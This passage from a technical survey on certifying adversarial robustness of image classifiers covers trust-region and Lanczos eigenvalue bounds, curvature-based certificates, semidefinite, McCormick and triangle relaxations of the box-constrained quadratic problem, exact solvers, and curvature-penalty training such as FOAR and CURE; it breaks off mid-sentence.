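The best D(σ) equals the maximum over the ball even though H is indefinite, whereas a multiplier usually gives only an upper bound on a nonconvex problem. *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) studies a reformulation that explains why. If λmax is positive and σ = λmax, the shifted function is concave, at least as large as the original everywhere in the ball, and equal to it on the surface.

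If a maximiser of the shifted function lies inside the ball, the function's slope there is zero. The shifted function also has no curvature along the top eigenvector, so its value stays constant from the maximiser to the surface in that direction. It therefore always has a maximiser on the surface, where it equals the original function, so the original function reaches the bound.

The argument fails for the box, because the two functions agree only at its corners and a move along the eigenvector usually ends on a face. Even a small change to the ball, such as adding one linear inequality, can open a gap, according to *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems* (2015). Replacing the ball with a different single quadratic constraint opens no gap, which Wang (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, attributes to the S-lemma,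 a theorem about when one quadratic inequality implies another. One can therefore use an ellipsoid that fits the box better than the ball, which leads to the semidefinite relaxation.

Maximising the shifted function with σ = λmax over the box is a concave problem. Because the box lies inside the ball, the maximum never exceeds the trust-region bound. It also never exceeds the sum of the separate bounds, because the subtracted term ½δᵀ(σI − H)δ is never negative. The table compares the bounds on the three-variable example with different gradients.

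| Gradient g | True maximum | Absolute sum | ε‖g‖₁ plus eigenvalue bound | Trust region | Shifted function on the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5.45 | 5 |

Trust-region problems are also fast to solve. Hazan and Koren (2014), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Trust Region Problems*, gave the first algorithm whose running time is provably close to linear in the number of nonzero entries of H. It bisects over one variable and computes one approximate eigenvalue per step. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's reformulation needs only one eigenvalue computation, followed by accelerated gradient steps. Computing the bound at many radii can reuse most of the computation. In four test problems with 10,000 variables, Al Daas and Gould found that the solutions for a wide range of multipliers lie almost exactly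 in a space of 35 to 38 dimensions.

### Estimating the largest eigenvalue

For a CIFAR-10 image, one can compute H in full and find all its eigenvalues. For an ImageNet photograph, H has 23 billion entries. Automatic differentiation avoids this by computing the product Hv for a given vector v at the cost of a few gradient computations. The Lanczos method estimates λmax from such products:

1. Start with a random unit vector v₁.
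2. Compute Hvᵢ and record αᵢ = vᵢᵀHvᵢ.
3. Subtract from Hvᵢ its components along vᵢ and vᵢ₋₁. Record the length βᵢ of what remains, and rescale the remainder to length 1 to get vᵢ₊₁.
4. After m products, form the m × m matrix with the αᵢ on its diagonal and the βᵢ next to it. Its largest eigenvalue is the estimate.

*Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (Urschel, 2020) explains that the estimate is the largest value of vᵀHv/‖v‖² over the span of v₁, …, vₘ. Because this span may not include the whole space, the estimate can't exceed λmax and approaches it from below. Until it has converged, ½dε² times the estimate may be too small to be an upper bound.

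On the three-variable example, a run from (1, 0, 0) gives the estimates 0, 1.87 and 2, and so the bounds 0, 2.81 and 3. The first bound is below the true maximum of 2. A run from (1, 1, 0) produces only vectors whose first two coordinates are equal, so it converges to the wrong eigenvalue, 0.73. The resulting "bound" of 1.10 is also too low, so even a run that appears to have converged may not give a valid bound.

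A random start makes it possible to quantify the risk. Urschel quotes a theorem by Kuczyński and Woźniakowski for positive definite matrices. It extends to indefinite ones if the error is measured against the spread λmax − λmin, because adding a multiple of the identity shifts every estimate equally. The probability that the error after m products exceeds a share η of the spread is at most

1.648 √d · exp(−√η(2m − 1)).

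For d = 3,072, the error falls below 1% of the spread after 93 products, except with probability one in a million. The same run also estimates λmin. If rounding errors are negligible, adding 1.1% of the estimated spread to the estimate of λmax gives an upper bound on λmax that fails with probability at most two in a million.

The largest absolute row sum of a matrix is always at least λmax and can be computed without iteration. You and Lee use it to show that no eigenvalue of the softmax matrix S exceeds ½. For the box problem, substituting it for λmax in the eigenvalue bound never gives a tighter result than the absolute-sum bound. On the example it gives 4.5 instead of 4.

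Trust-region solvers can also work from Hessian-vector products. The Lanczos-based solver in *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026), which handles a related problem with a cubic penalty, needs one product per basis vector. But a solver that searches a subspace returns a point in the ball whose value may be below the ball's maximum. To get an upper bound, one can choose σ safely above λmax, compute the residual r = g − (σI − H)δ at the solver's point δ, and add ‖r‖²/(2(σ − λmax)) to the shifted function's value there.

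### Fixing the multiplier in advance

Two defences apply the same multiplier to the network itself instead of its Taylor expansion. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, fix σ before training. For each training input, their attacker maximises

ℓ(x + δ) − ½σ‖δ‖²,

with no hard limit on the size of δ. (Their own penalty parameter γ corresponds to ½σ.) Suppose the loss is smooth with constant L, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The curvature of the loss then never exceeds L, so the penalised loss is strictly concave whenever σ > L, and gradient ascent finds its global maximum. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

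For a single input, the argument behind D(σ) shows that the loss within distance R is at most ½σR² plus the maximum of the penalised loss. A fixed σ makes this bound tight for some radii and loose for others. In the three-variable example with R² = 3, σ = 2 gives the trust-region bound of 3, and σ = 3 gives 4.5. σ = 1 gives no bound, because the penalised function grows without limit along (1, −1, 0).

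Sinha and colleagues' certificate bounds the expected loss under every data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. Here, this means that the attacker may move inputs as long as the average squared distance stays within a limit, so a few inputs can move a long way if the others move little. A bound on the average loss also doesn't identify which inputs keep their correct label. The certificate needs an additional error term to cover new data beyond the sample. Sinha and colleagues warn that this term may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out of their plots.

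They tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with ELU activations, which resemble ReLU but have no kink. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. All the methods they compared were at least 99% accurate on unperturbed test images. Theirs matched or beat the others against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large perturbations. Resisting large perturbations requires a small σ, and once σ falls below L, the inner problem need not be concave and the method is a heuristic like the others. ReLU networks have no guarantee at any σ, because their gradient jumps.

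### Bounding the curvature everywhere

Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* certifies individual inputs. Let F be the correct class's logit minus a rival's, so the rival wins where F is negative. Singla and Feizi compute numbers m < 0 and M > 0 such that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of F lies between m and M at every input. The attacker wants to minimise F, and F + ½σ‖δ‖² is convex whenever σ ≥ −m. Because the bound m holds at every input, minimising this function gives a guarantee about the network with no Taylor error.

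Certifying a radius requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest point with F = 0. Minimising ½‖δ‖² + ηF gives a lower bound for each multiplier η > 0, and the best certificate uses the η that makes this bound largest. Dividing the objective by η shows that 1/η takes the place of σ. If the minimiser satisfies F = 0, it is provably the nearest point on the decision boundary. After training that kept the curvature low, this happened for 44% of MNIST test images with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer one, compared with 2% and 0.01% after ordinary training.

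The certificate's quality depends on m and M. For two layers, Singla and Feizi replace each hidden unit's second derivative with its most extreme possible value. For deeper networks they multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and this bound grows quickly with depth. In sigmoid networks with ordinary training, the average certified radius fell from 0.49 with two layers to 0.07 with three and 0.005 with four. Adding the curvature bound to the training loss raised these radii to 0.85, 1.08 and 1.05, and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

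The next table gives their results on MNIST, at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, for softplus networks trained with both the attack's perturbations and the curvature penalty. The comparison methods are convex relaxations and interval methods, which bound each unit's range in turn.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 44.96% |
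| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 44.66% |

These were large gains in 2020, but by default Singla and Feizi check only the class with the second-largest logit, whereas a complete guarantee needs the smallest radius over all rival classes. The radius is also Euclidean. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so the largest box inside a ball of radius 1.58 has ε = 1.58/√784 ≈ 0.056.

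### Curvature certificates since 2024

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the optimisation by a formula. If the gradient of F changes by at most L times the distance moved, then F can fall by at most ‖∇F‖r + ½Lr² within distance r. Setting this equal to F(x) gives the certified radius

r = (−‖∇F‖ + √(‖∇F‖² + 2L·F(x)))/L,

and the smallest r over all rival classes is the certificate. With F(x) = 2 and ‖∇F‖ = 1, the radius is 1.24 for L = 1 and 0.78 for L = 4. Given the same curvature bound, Singla and Feizi's optimisation certifies at least as large a radius, because it works with F itself and not with a quadratic that lies below it.

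The gradient term in this formula is essential. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published certificate that is based on the flatness of the loss and omits this term. In a counterexample, the certificate gave an upper bound of 0.0001 on the rise in loss within a radius of 0.030, but a perturbation of length 0.010 raised the loss by 0.0023.

To bound L, Entesari and colleagues work through the network layer by layer. When one function feeds into another, the curvature of the combination is at most

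(inner curvature) × (outer slope) + (outer curvature) × (inner slope)²,

where each factor is a bound over all inputs. Unlike Singla and Feizi's method, this handles convolutional and residual networks efficiently. They also tighten the constants by fixing one of the two points being compared at x, since a certificate for x only compares x with its neighbours. For the function tanh, the steepest line from any other point on the curve to the point at 2 has slope below 0.582, while the global limit is 1.

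They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the curvature bound. For each Euclidean radius, the last row of the table gives the largest box that fits inside the ball.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fully connected layers, standard training | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same network, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
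| 6 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, standard training | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same network, curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| ε of the box inside the ball | | 0.65/255 | 1.30/255 | 1.95/255 |

At the smallest radius, the box is narrower than one brightness level of an 8-bit image. A ball containing the box for the usual ε = 8/255 would need a radius of 443/255, four times the largest in the table.

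For Euclidean attacks, the certificates can be nearly exact. On another six-layer network, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images at radius 36/255, and 48.46% were still classified correctly under a PGD attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so better certification could add at most 1.3 points. At that radius, a defender who needs a guarantee over the box loses far more by enclosing it in a ball than by bounding the curvature.

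Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, return to the Hessian at x and account for the Taylor error explicitly. If the Hessian changes by at most L₂ times the distance moved, a function exceeds its quadratic model by at most L₂‖δ‖³/6. Over the box, their bound on the rise is

ε‖g‖₁ + ½dε²λmax + L₂(√d·ε)³/6,

with λmax replaced by zero if it is negative. The first two terms are the separate bounds from above, and the last makes them valid for the network itself.

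For Euclidean balls they also bound the terms separately, and describe exact maximisation as generally intractable. But if H has a positive eigenvalue, the trust-region solution lies on the surface of the ball, where the cubic term is also largest, so the exact maximum is the trust-region value plus L₂R³/6. They report that tighter numerical methods brought only modest gains in their experiments.

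Entesari and Fazlyab tested the box version on a network that steers a simulated quadrotor from six inputs. Their verifier splits the box into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. Using the Hessian reduced the number of branches from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds, compared with a method that uses only the gradient and a curvature bound. At a tolerance ten times finer, the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds. Splitting works with six inputs, but halving every side of a CIFAR-10 box once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

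Low curvature bounds usually require special training. For a pretrained attention-based model, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found that a curvature bound computed from products of norms was 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature in its samples. When the curvature term dominates the radius formula, r is proportional to 1/√L, so an overestimate of that size would make the certified radius 25 to 49 times smaller.

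Training for low curvature may conflict with empirical robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training worked best when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The curvature bounds of both Singla and Feizi and Entesari and colleagues grow in proportion to this maximum, which is 0.25 for softplus.

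## Semidefinite and linear relaxations of the box problem

The semidefinite relaxation limits each coordinate separately, unlike the ball, and linear inequalities on the products δᵢδⱼ can tighten it further. In the three-variable example, the ball gives a bound of 3 and the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.25. Adding one such inequality lowers the bound to the true maximum of 2.

### From products to a matrix

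The derivation takes four steps:

1. Absorb the gradient. Write δ = εz, so that every zᵢ lies between −1 and 1, and multiply the gradient term by an extra coordinate z₀ that must be 1 or −1. The rise of the quadratic model becomes zᵀAz, where A₀₀ = 0, A₀ᵢ = ½εgᵢ and Aᵢⱼ = ½ε²Hᵢⱼ. A solution with z₀ = −1 does no harm, because reversing every sign leaves zᵀAz unchanged.
2. Replace the products by a matrix. With X = zzᵀ, so that Xᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ, the objective is Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, which is linear in X.
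3. List the properties of X. It is positive semidefinite, because vᵀXv = (vᵀz)² for every v. It has X₀₀ = 1, its other diagonal entries are at most 1, and its rank is one. Conversely, every matrix with these properties comes from a point in the box.
4. Drop the rank condition, which is the only one that makes the problem hard.

The remaining problem is a semidefinite program, which maximises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices that satisfy linear constraints. Interior-point methods solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. Every δ in the box still corresponds to a permitted X, so the program's optimum is an upper bound on the maximum over the box.

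Every positive semidefinite matrix is a matrix of inner products, so this is the relaxation that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm rounds, except that the diagonal entries may be smaller than 1. This difference matters for coordinates with negative curvature.

In the three-variable example, the optimal X contains the cosines found earlier, X₁₂ = −7/8 and X₁₃ = X₂₃ = −1/4, which give the bound of 2.25. No point δ in the box has these values as its products δ₁δ₂, δ₁δ₃ and δ₂δ₃. Those three products multiply to (δ₁δ₂δ₃)², which cannot be negative, but the values in X multiply to −7/128.

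### The dual as a certificate

To derive the dual, attach a multiplier Dᵢ ≥ 0 to the limit on each diagonal entry and collect the multipliers in a diagonal matrix D. For every permitted X,

Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ ≤ Σ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ + Σ Dᵢ(1 − Xᵢᵢ) = Σ Dᵢ − Σ (D − A)ᵢⱼXᵢⱼ.

If D − A is positive semidefinite, the last sum is never negative, so Σ Dᵢ is an upper bound. The dual problem is to find the D that gives the smallest such bound. Its optimum equals that of the relaxation because some positive definite X satisfies all the inequality constraints strictly.

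Nobody needs to know how a solver found D in order to check the bound. For any z in the box,

zᵀAz = zᵀDz − zᵀ(D − A)z ≤ Σ Dᵢ,

and one eigenvalue computation confirms that D − A is positive semidefinite. On the three-variable example, D = diag(1, 1, ¼) gives

f(δ) = δ₁² + δ₂² + ¼δ₃² − (δ₁ + δ₂ + ½δ₃)² ≤ 2.25 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + ½δ₃)².

This identity also explains the gap of 0.25. At a corner, |δ₁ + δ₂ + ½δ₃| is at least ½, so f is at most 2. The relaxation doesn't require the coordinates to be ±1, so the square can be zero.

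A numerical solver may return a D that narrowly fails the test. If the smallest eigenvalue of D − A is −μ, adding μ to every diagonal entry of D makes the certificate valid. For example, the diagonal entries of D = diag(1, 1, 0.2) sum to 2.2, but μ is 0.045, so the valid bound is 2.2 + 3 · 0.045 ≈ 2.33. The correction takes more work when a relaxation contains further inequalities. *Fix and Bound* (Locatelli, Piccialli and Sudoso, 2022) sets the negative eigenvalues of the dual matrix to zero and then solves a linear program for the other multipliers.

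The eigenvalue bound is the special case in which all entries of D are equal. Without a gradient, D = tI passes the test when t is at least ½ε²λmax, and the smallest such t gives a sum of ½dε²λmax. In the example, D is then diag(1, 1, 1) and the bound is 3. Lowering the third entry accounts for all of the improvement to 2.25. With a gradient, letting D₀ differ from the other entries gives the trust-region bound. The semidefinite bound is therefore never worse than the eigenvalue bound or the trust-region bound.

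Each D defines an ellipsoid that contains the box, and minimising over D in the dual gives the lowest bound available from these ellipsoids. This removes the worst weakness of the ball. For the Hessian that couples only coordinates 1 and 2 with strength h, the eigenvalue bound was 1,536 times the true maximum on a CIFAR-10 image. Setting D₁ = D₂ = ½ε²h and all other entries to zero gives a bound of ε²h, which equals the true maximum.

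### McCormick inequalities

Linear programs are usually cheaper to solve than semidefinite ones, and they can also constrain the products. Take ε = 1. Inside the box, 1 − δᵢ and 1 + δᵢ are never negative, and neither is the product of two such factors. Multiplying out (1 − δᵢ)(1 − δⱼ) ≥ 0 and replacing δᵢδⱼ by Xᵢⱼ gives Xᵢⱼ ≥ δᵢ + δⱼ − 1. The other three choices of signs are similar, and together they say

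|δᵢ + δⱼ| − 1 ≤ Xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − |δᵢ − δⱼ|.

These are the McCormick inequalities, from a 1976 paper by Garth McCormick. Many papers call them RLT inequalities, after the reformulation-linearization technique, which multiplies constraints together in this way.

For a fixed δ, each Xᵢⱼ should sit at whichever end of its range suits the sign of Hᵢⱼ. Qiu and Yıldırım use this to eliminate X. In the notation used here, the McCormick bound is the maximum over the box of

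gᵀδ + ½ Σ |Hᵢⱼ|(1 − |δᵢ ∓ δⱼ|),

with the minus sign where Hᵢⱼ is positive and the plus sign where it is negative. The function is concave and piecewise linear, and it has only d variables instead of one for every pair.

On the three-variable example, the McCormick relaxation equals 4 − 2|δ₁ + δ₂| − |δ₁ + δ₃| − |δ₂ + δ₃|, which peaks at 4 in the centre of the box. Without a gradient, the peak is always at the centre, and the bound is the sum of the absolute values of the couplings. Adding a gradient can make the bound exact. With g = (1, −1, 0), the McCormick bound and the true maximum are both 4, while the semidefinite relaxation gives 4.20.

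The McCormick inequalities are also exact for two of the easy cases. If no entry of H is negative, maximising the concave function above is the linear program for minimum cut, which always has an optimal solution at a corner. If the interaction graph is a forest and the diagonal of H is nonnegative, exactness follows from a 1989 theorem by Manfred Padberg, quoted in *A second-order cone representable class of nonconvex quadratic programs* (Dey and Khajavirad, 2026).

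### Triangle inequalities

The McCormick inequalities treat each pair separately, so they miss the conflict that makes the three-variable example interesting. Three signs have an odd sum, so (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)² is at least 1. Expanding the square gives

X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃ ≥ −1.

By the corner lemma, the inequality also holds inside the box. The relaxed objective of the example is −2X₁₂ − X₁₃ − X₂₃. The triangle inequality gives −(X₁₂ + X₁₃ + X₂₃) ≤ 1, and the McCormick inequalities give −X₁₂ ≤ 1. Adding these proves a bound of 2 without using a semidefinite matrix.

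Reversing the signs of coordinates gives four triangle inequalities for each triple. If the triple includes the extra coordinate z₀, they are the McCormick inequalities for the other two.

Triangle inequalities alone give weaker bounds as the number of variables grows. For the complete graph on 100 vertices, f = −Σ δᵢδⱼ has a maximum of 50. Setting every Xᵢⱼ to −1/3 satisfies every triangle inequality and gives 4,950/3 = 1,650. With ones on the diagonal, this matrix is not positive semidefinite, because its entries have a negative sum. The semidefinite relaxation therefore excludes it, and gives exactly 50. Strong bounds combine triangle inequalities with the semidefinite constraint.

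The table lists the bounds so far. The middle columns use the three-variable example with different gradients, and the fifth column uses the complete graph without a gradient.

| Bound | g = (0, 0, 0) | g = (0, 0, 1) | g = (1, −1, 0) | 100 variables | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50 | Up to 2^d corners |
| Absolute sum | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4,950 | One pass over H |
| ε‖g‖₁ plus eigenvalue | 3 | 4 | 5 | 50 | About 100 Hessian-vector products |
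| Trust region | 3 | 3.33 | 5.45 | 50 | A few eigenvalue computations |
| Shifted function on the box | 3 | 3.33 | 5 | 50 | A concave quadratic program |
| McCormick | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4,950 | A linear program with about d²/2 pairs |
| Semidefinite | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.20 | 50 | About d³ operations per step, times a constant |
| Semidefinite + McCormick | 2.25 | 3 | 4 | 50 | The same, with 2d² inequalities |
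| McCormick + triangle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1,650 | A linear program with ⅔d³ inequalities |

Which solver is fastest depends on the number of inequalities. For the plain semidefinite relaxation of maximum cut, *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found the interior-point solver Mosek much faster than SCS and SDPLR at every size and density tested. With McCormick and triangle inequalities added, Locatelli and colleagues needed 533 to 1,000 seconds with Mosek on problems with 150 variables, but 134 to 234 seconds with SDPNAL+, a less precise solver that handles many inequalities better.

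### When the relaxations are exact

For a concave quadratic, the semidefinite relaxation always gives the true maximum. It is also exact if the gradient and the off-diagonal entries of H are all nonnegative, even when H has negative diagonal entries. In the second case, an optimal X gives a point z in the box with zᵢ = √Xᵢᵢ. Because X is positive semidefinite, Xᵢⱼ ≤ √(XᵢᵢXⱼⱼ) = zᵢzⱼ, so the objective value at z is at least as large as at X. Dey and Khajavirad quote a similar condition for boxes whose coordinates run from 0 to 1.

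For every quadratic, Qiu and Yıldırım characterise when each relaxation is exact. Let r(δ) be the best value the relaxation can reach with δ fixed. The function r is concave and never lies below the quadratic, and its maximum is the relaxation's bound. With McCormick inequalities alone, r equals the quadratic only at corners and at points where the coordinates strictly inside their intervals have no curvature or coupling among themselves. With the semidefinite constraint added, r also equals the quadratic wherever the quadratic is concave in those inner coordinates, which is the case at every local maximum.

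The relaxation is therefore exact when r attains its maximum at a point where it equals the quadratic. In the three-variable example, r and f both equal 2 at the maximising corner (1, −1, 1), but r rises to 2.25 at the centre, where f is 0, so the relaxation is inexact. Qiu and Yıldırım use their characterisation in algorithms that generate instances known in advance to be exact or inexact. These instances are useful for testing solvers, but for a given Hessian one still has to solve the relaxation.

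Kurt Anstreicher and Samuel Burer proved in 2010 that the semidefinite and McCormick constraints together are exact for every quadratic in two variables. The three-variable example shows that they are not always exact with three.

### The link with the Boolean problem

The Boolean quadric polytope is the set of weighted averages of the vectors that list a corner's coordinates and their pairwise products. Any linear inequality that holds on this polytope constrains the attacker's choice of signs, and researchers have catalogued large families of such inequalities. Burer and Adam Letchford proved in 2009 that all these inequalities also hold for points inside the box. The inequalities contain no squares, so the corner lemma applies again.

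They also showed that the box allows the same averages as its corners if the squares Xᵢᵢ are ignored. Any further difficulty of the box problem therefore comes from the squares, and hence from negative diagonal entries of H. Padberg showed that the McCormick and triangle inequalities describe the Boolean polytope completely for three variables, so these inequalities give the exact maximum when there are three variables and H has a nonnegative diagonal, as in the table.

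Burer and Letchford found a quadratic with a negative diagonal entry for which these inequalities fail, even with the semidefinite constraint added. On the box 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, it is

3x₁ + x₂ − 2.25x₁² + x₃² − 6x₁x₂ − 6x₁x₃ − x₂x₃.

Its maximum is 1, which it reaches at (⅔, 0, 0) and at several corners. The relaxation gives 1.0929.

Anstreicher and Puges (2025), in *Extended Triangle Inequalities for Nonconvex Box-Constrained Quadratic Programming*, derive new inequalities for such cases. One of them follows from two facts about numbers between 0 and 1:

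- x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) ≥ 0, so x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁ ≤ x₁x₂x₃;
- (x₁ − x₂x₃)² ≥ 0, so 2x₁x₂x₃ ≤ x₁² + x₂²x₃² ≤ x₁² + x₂x₃.

Doubling the first and combining it with the second gives

2X₁₂ + 2X₁₃ − 2x₁ ≤ X₁₁ + X₂₃.

The square X₁₁ appears on the right, so the inequality stops the relaxation from making it too small. This only helps when the diagonal entry is negative, because then a smaller X₁₁ increases the objective. Otherwise the older inequalities already imply the new one.

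Anstreicher and Puges found 96 inequalities of this kind for each triple of variables, in three families. They also give a stronger version that adds a variable t for the triple product x₁x₂x₃ and requires t² ≤ X₁₁X₂₃. On Burer and Letchford's example, the first family lowers the bound to 1.0661, all three families lower it to 1.0588, and the stronger version gives exactly 1.

To estimate the worst case for three variables, they searched over random objectives with coefficient vectors of length 1. The largest gap they found was 0.0625 with the semidefinite and McCormick constraints, 0.0188 after adding triangle inequalities, and 0.0086 with the stronger version of the new inequalities. A random search may miss the worst objective, so these figures are lower bounds on the worst gaps.

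For larger problems, Anstreicher had shown earlier that adding the triangle inequalities to the semidefinite and McCormick constraints gives the exact maximum for 53 of 54 standard test problems with 20 to 60 variables. The new inequalities did not improve the bound for the remaining problem. Anstreicher and Puges generated small random problems and kept 12, with 5 to 10 variables, for which the older relaxation was not exact. The first family closed the gap for 4 of them, all three families together closed it for 2 more, and the stronger version closed it for another 5. For the last problem, the gap shrank from 0.206 to 0.003.

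A relaxation can give a tight bound without giving a good attack. In one of their 10-variable problems, the maximum was 159.2 and the older relaxation gave an upper bound of 160.0, which is 0.5% too high. But the x in the relaxation's solution gave an objective of only 118.2. An attacker would have to improve that point, for instance with PGD.

### Sparse problems

Adding every valid inequality is impractical when all coordinates interact, but far fewer are needed when the Hessian is sparse. If no two continuous coordinates (those with a negative diagonal entry in H) interact, Dey and Khajavirad can write the box problem exactly as a convex program with second-order cone constraints, which limit the length of a vector and usually take less computation than a semidefinite matrix constraint. But the program can be exponentially large, needing on the order of 2^d variables and inequalities for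 a dense quadratic with only one continuous coordinate.

Khajavirad (2026), in *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs*, allows continuous coordinates to interact in small groups. The method multiplies the matrix in a group's semidefinite constraint by nonnegative factors such as x₄(1 − x₅), where x₄ and x₅ are other variables, then replaces each higher-degree product with a new variable. The relaxation is exact if every connected group of continuous coordinates has at most two members, and a known description of the three-variable case extends this to groups of three. The relaxation has polynomial size if the treewidth and each continuous coordinate's number of interactions are also bounded.

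These theorems are compatible with the NP-hardness of the box problem at treewidth two, because the hard instances link their continuous coordinates in a long chain. The polynomial-size guarantee does not apply to an image classifier's dense Hessian.

### What exact solvers can do

Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem. The solver computes an upper bound and compares it with the objective value at the best point found so far. If the two differ, it picks a coordinate and creates one subproblem for each end of the interval. A continuous coordinate needs a third subproblem, in which the slope along that coordinate is zero. The solver discards any subproblem whose upper bound is no better than the best value found.

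The tightness of the bound largely determines how many subproblems the solver must examine. Locatelli and colleagues use the semidefinite relaxation with McCormick and triangle inequalities at every step. On 45 standard problems with 70 to 125 variables, the bound without triangle inequalities was at most 4% too high. With them, it was at most 0.74% too high, and 33 of the problems needed no splitting. The next table compares their solver with the commercial solver Gurobi on the densest problems, in which 75% of the coefficients are nonzero. There are three problems of each size, and both solvers ran on one laptop thread with a two-hour limit per problem.

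| Variables | Gurobi 10 | Locatelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 29–206 s | 16–33 s |
| 80 | 207–432 s | 21–43 s |
| 90 | 2,467–4,117 s | 27–68 s |
| 100 | One solved, in 6,664 s | 74–122 s |
| 125 | None solved | 435–719 s |

Gurobi was often faster on sparse problems, because its bounds took less computation and were good enough. But on the three problems with 125 variables and 25% density, it was faster only once, taking 11 seconds against the semidefinite solver's 58. It took 52 seconds against 42 on the second problem, and 4,007 against 340 on the third.

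For larger problems, Locatelli and colleagues also fix several coordinates at once. They pick coordinates that the relaxation puts very close to an end of their interval, then compute an upper bound assuming that at least one of them lies at the other end. If this bound is no better than the best known point, they can fix all the chosen coordinates at the nearby ends. Using four threads, the hardest of nine problems with 200 variables then took 11.4 hours instead of 19.8, and the easiest took six minutes.

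Lu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Quadratic Programming Solvers via Quadratic Nonconvex Reformulation*, call Locatelli's solver the fastest for box problems, but their own method beats it on smaller ones. They checked that Gurobi's initial bound is the McCormick bound. Their method solves the semidefinite relaxation once and uses its dual solution to divide the quadratic into a part that is easy to optimise and a remainder. When Gurobi applies McCormick inequalities to the remainder alone, its first bound matches that of the semidefinite relaxation with McCormick inequalities. The method was faster than Locatelli's solver on 79 of 81 standard problems with up to 90 variables. Locatelli's solver did better on 13 of 18 problems with 100 or more variables, since it recomputes the semidefinite bound at every split.

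An attack on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 variables, 15 times as many as the largest of these problems, and one on an ImageNet photograph has 150,528. For a single CIFAR-10 image, the plain semidefinite relaxation is practical to solve, because its matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries and only 3,073 constraints, which are on the diagonal. The McCormick inequalities would add 18.9 million constraints and the triangle inequalities another 19.3 billion, so a solver would have to add only the most violated ones. Even at one minute per bound, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 35 days. Storing X alone for the ImageNet photograph would take about 91 gigabytes.

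The small gaps on the test problems may not carry over to classifiers either. These problems have random coefficients and variables between 0 and 1, so at the centre of the box the gradient is about as strong as the couplings, which helps determine many of the signs. Large random matrices without a gradient are much harder, and the results on the sum-of-squares hierarchy imply that triangle inequalities cannot remove their 31% gap. An attacker's quadratic may lie anywhere between these cases. Its gradient term scales with ε and its curvature term with ε², so the relaxations should be tightest for small perturbations.

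## Training against a bound on the Taylor expansion

Adversarial training needs an estimate of the inner maximum for every image at every weight update, so a bound that takes a minute to compute is too slow. Several defences replace the search for this maximum with a formula that estimates the worst-case rise in the loss. They add the estimate to the ordinary loss as a penalty and train the network to minimise the sum. The penalties differ in how much of the quadratic model they keep.

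### The gradient alone: FOAR

The simplest penalty drops the Hessian and uses the exact first-order answer. Training then minimises

ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁,

which Ma and colleagues call first-order adversarial regularisation (FOAR). Each step needs one gradient with respect to the input. But the penalty itself contains that gradient, so the weight update must differentiate through it, a procedure known as double backpropagation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) computes penalties of this kind without double backpropagation. One way to do so is to use

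ε‖g‖₁ ≈ (ε/h)(ℓ(x + h·sign(g)) − ℓ(x))

for a small step h, and to treat sign(g) as a constant during the weight update. If h equals ε, the total becomes ℓ(x + ε·sign(g)), which is ordinary adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. The two defences therefore share a weakness: nothing stops the network from bending the loss upwards somewhere that the gradient at x does not reveal.

### Curvature along one direction: CURE

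Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise the bending itself, because curvature brings the decision boundary closer. Their starting point is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F² (the sum of the squared entries). It also equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard Gaussian entries. Estimating this average would take many Hessian-vector products, and most would be wasted, because only a few eigenvalues are large. Curvature regularisation (CURE) therefore uses a single direction, the sign vector of the gradient scaled to length 1, and penalises

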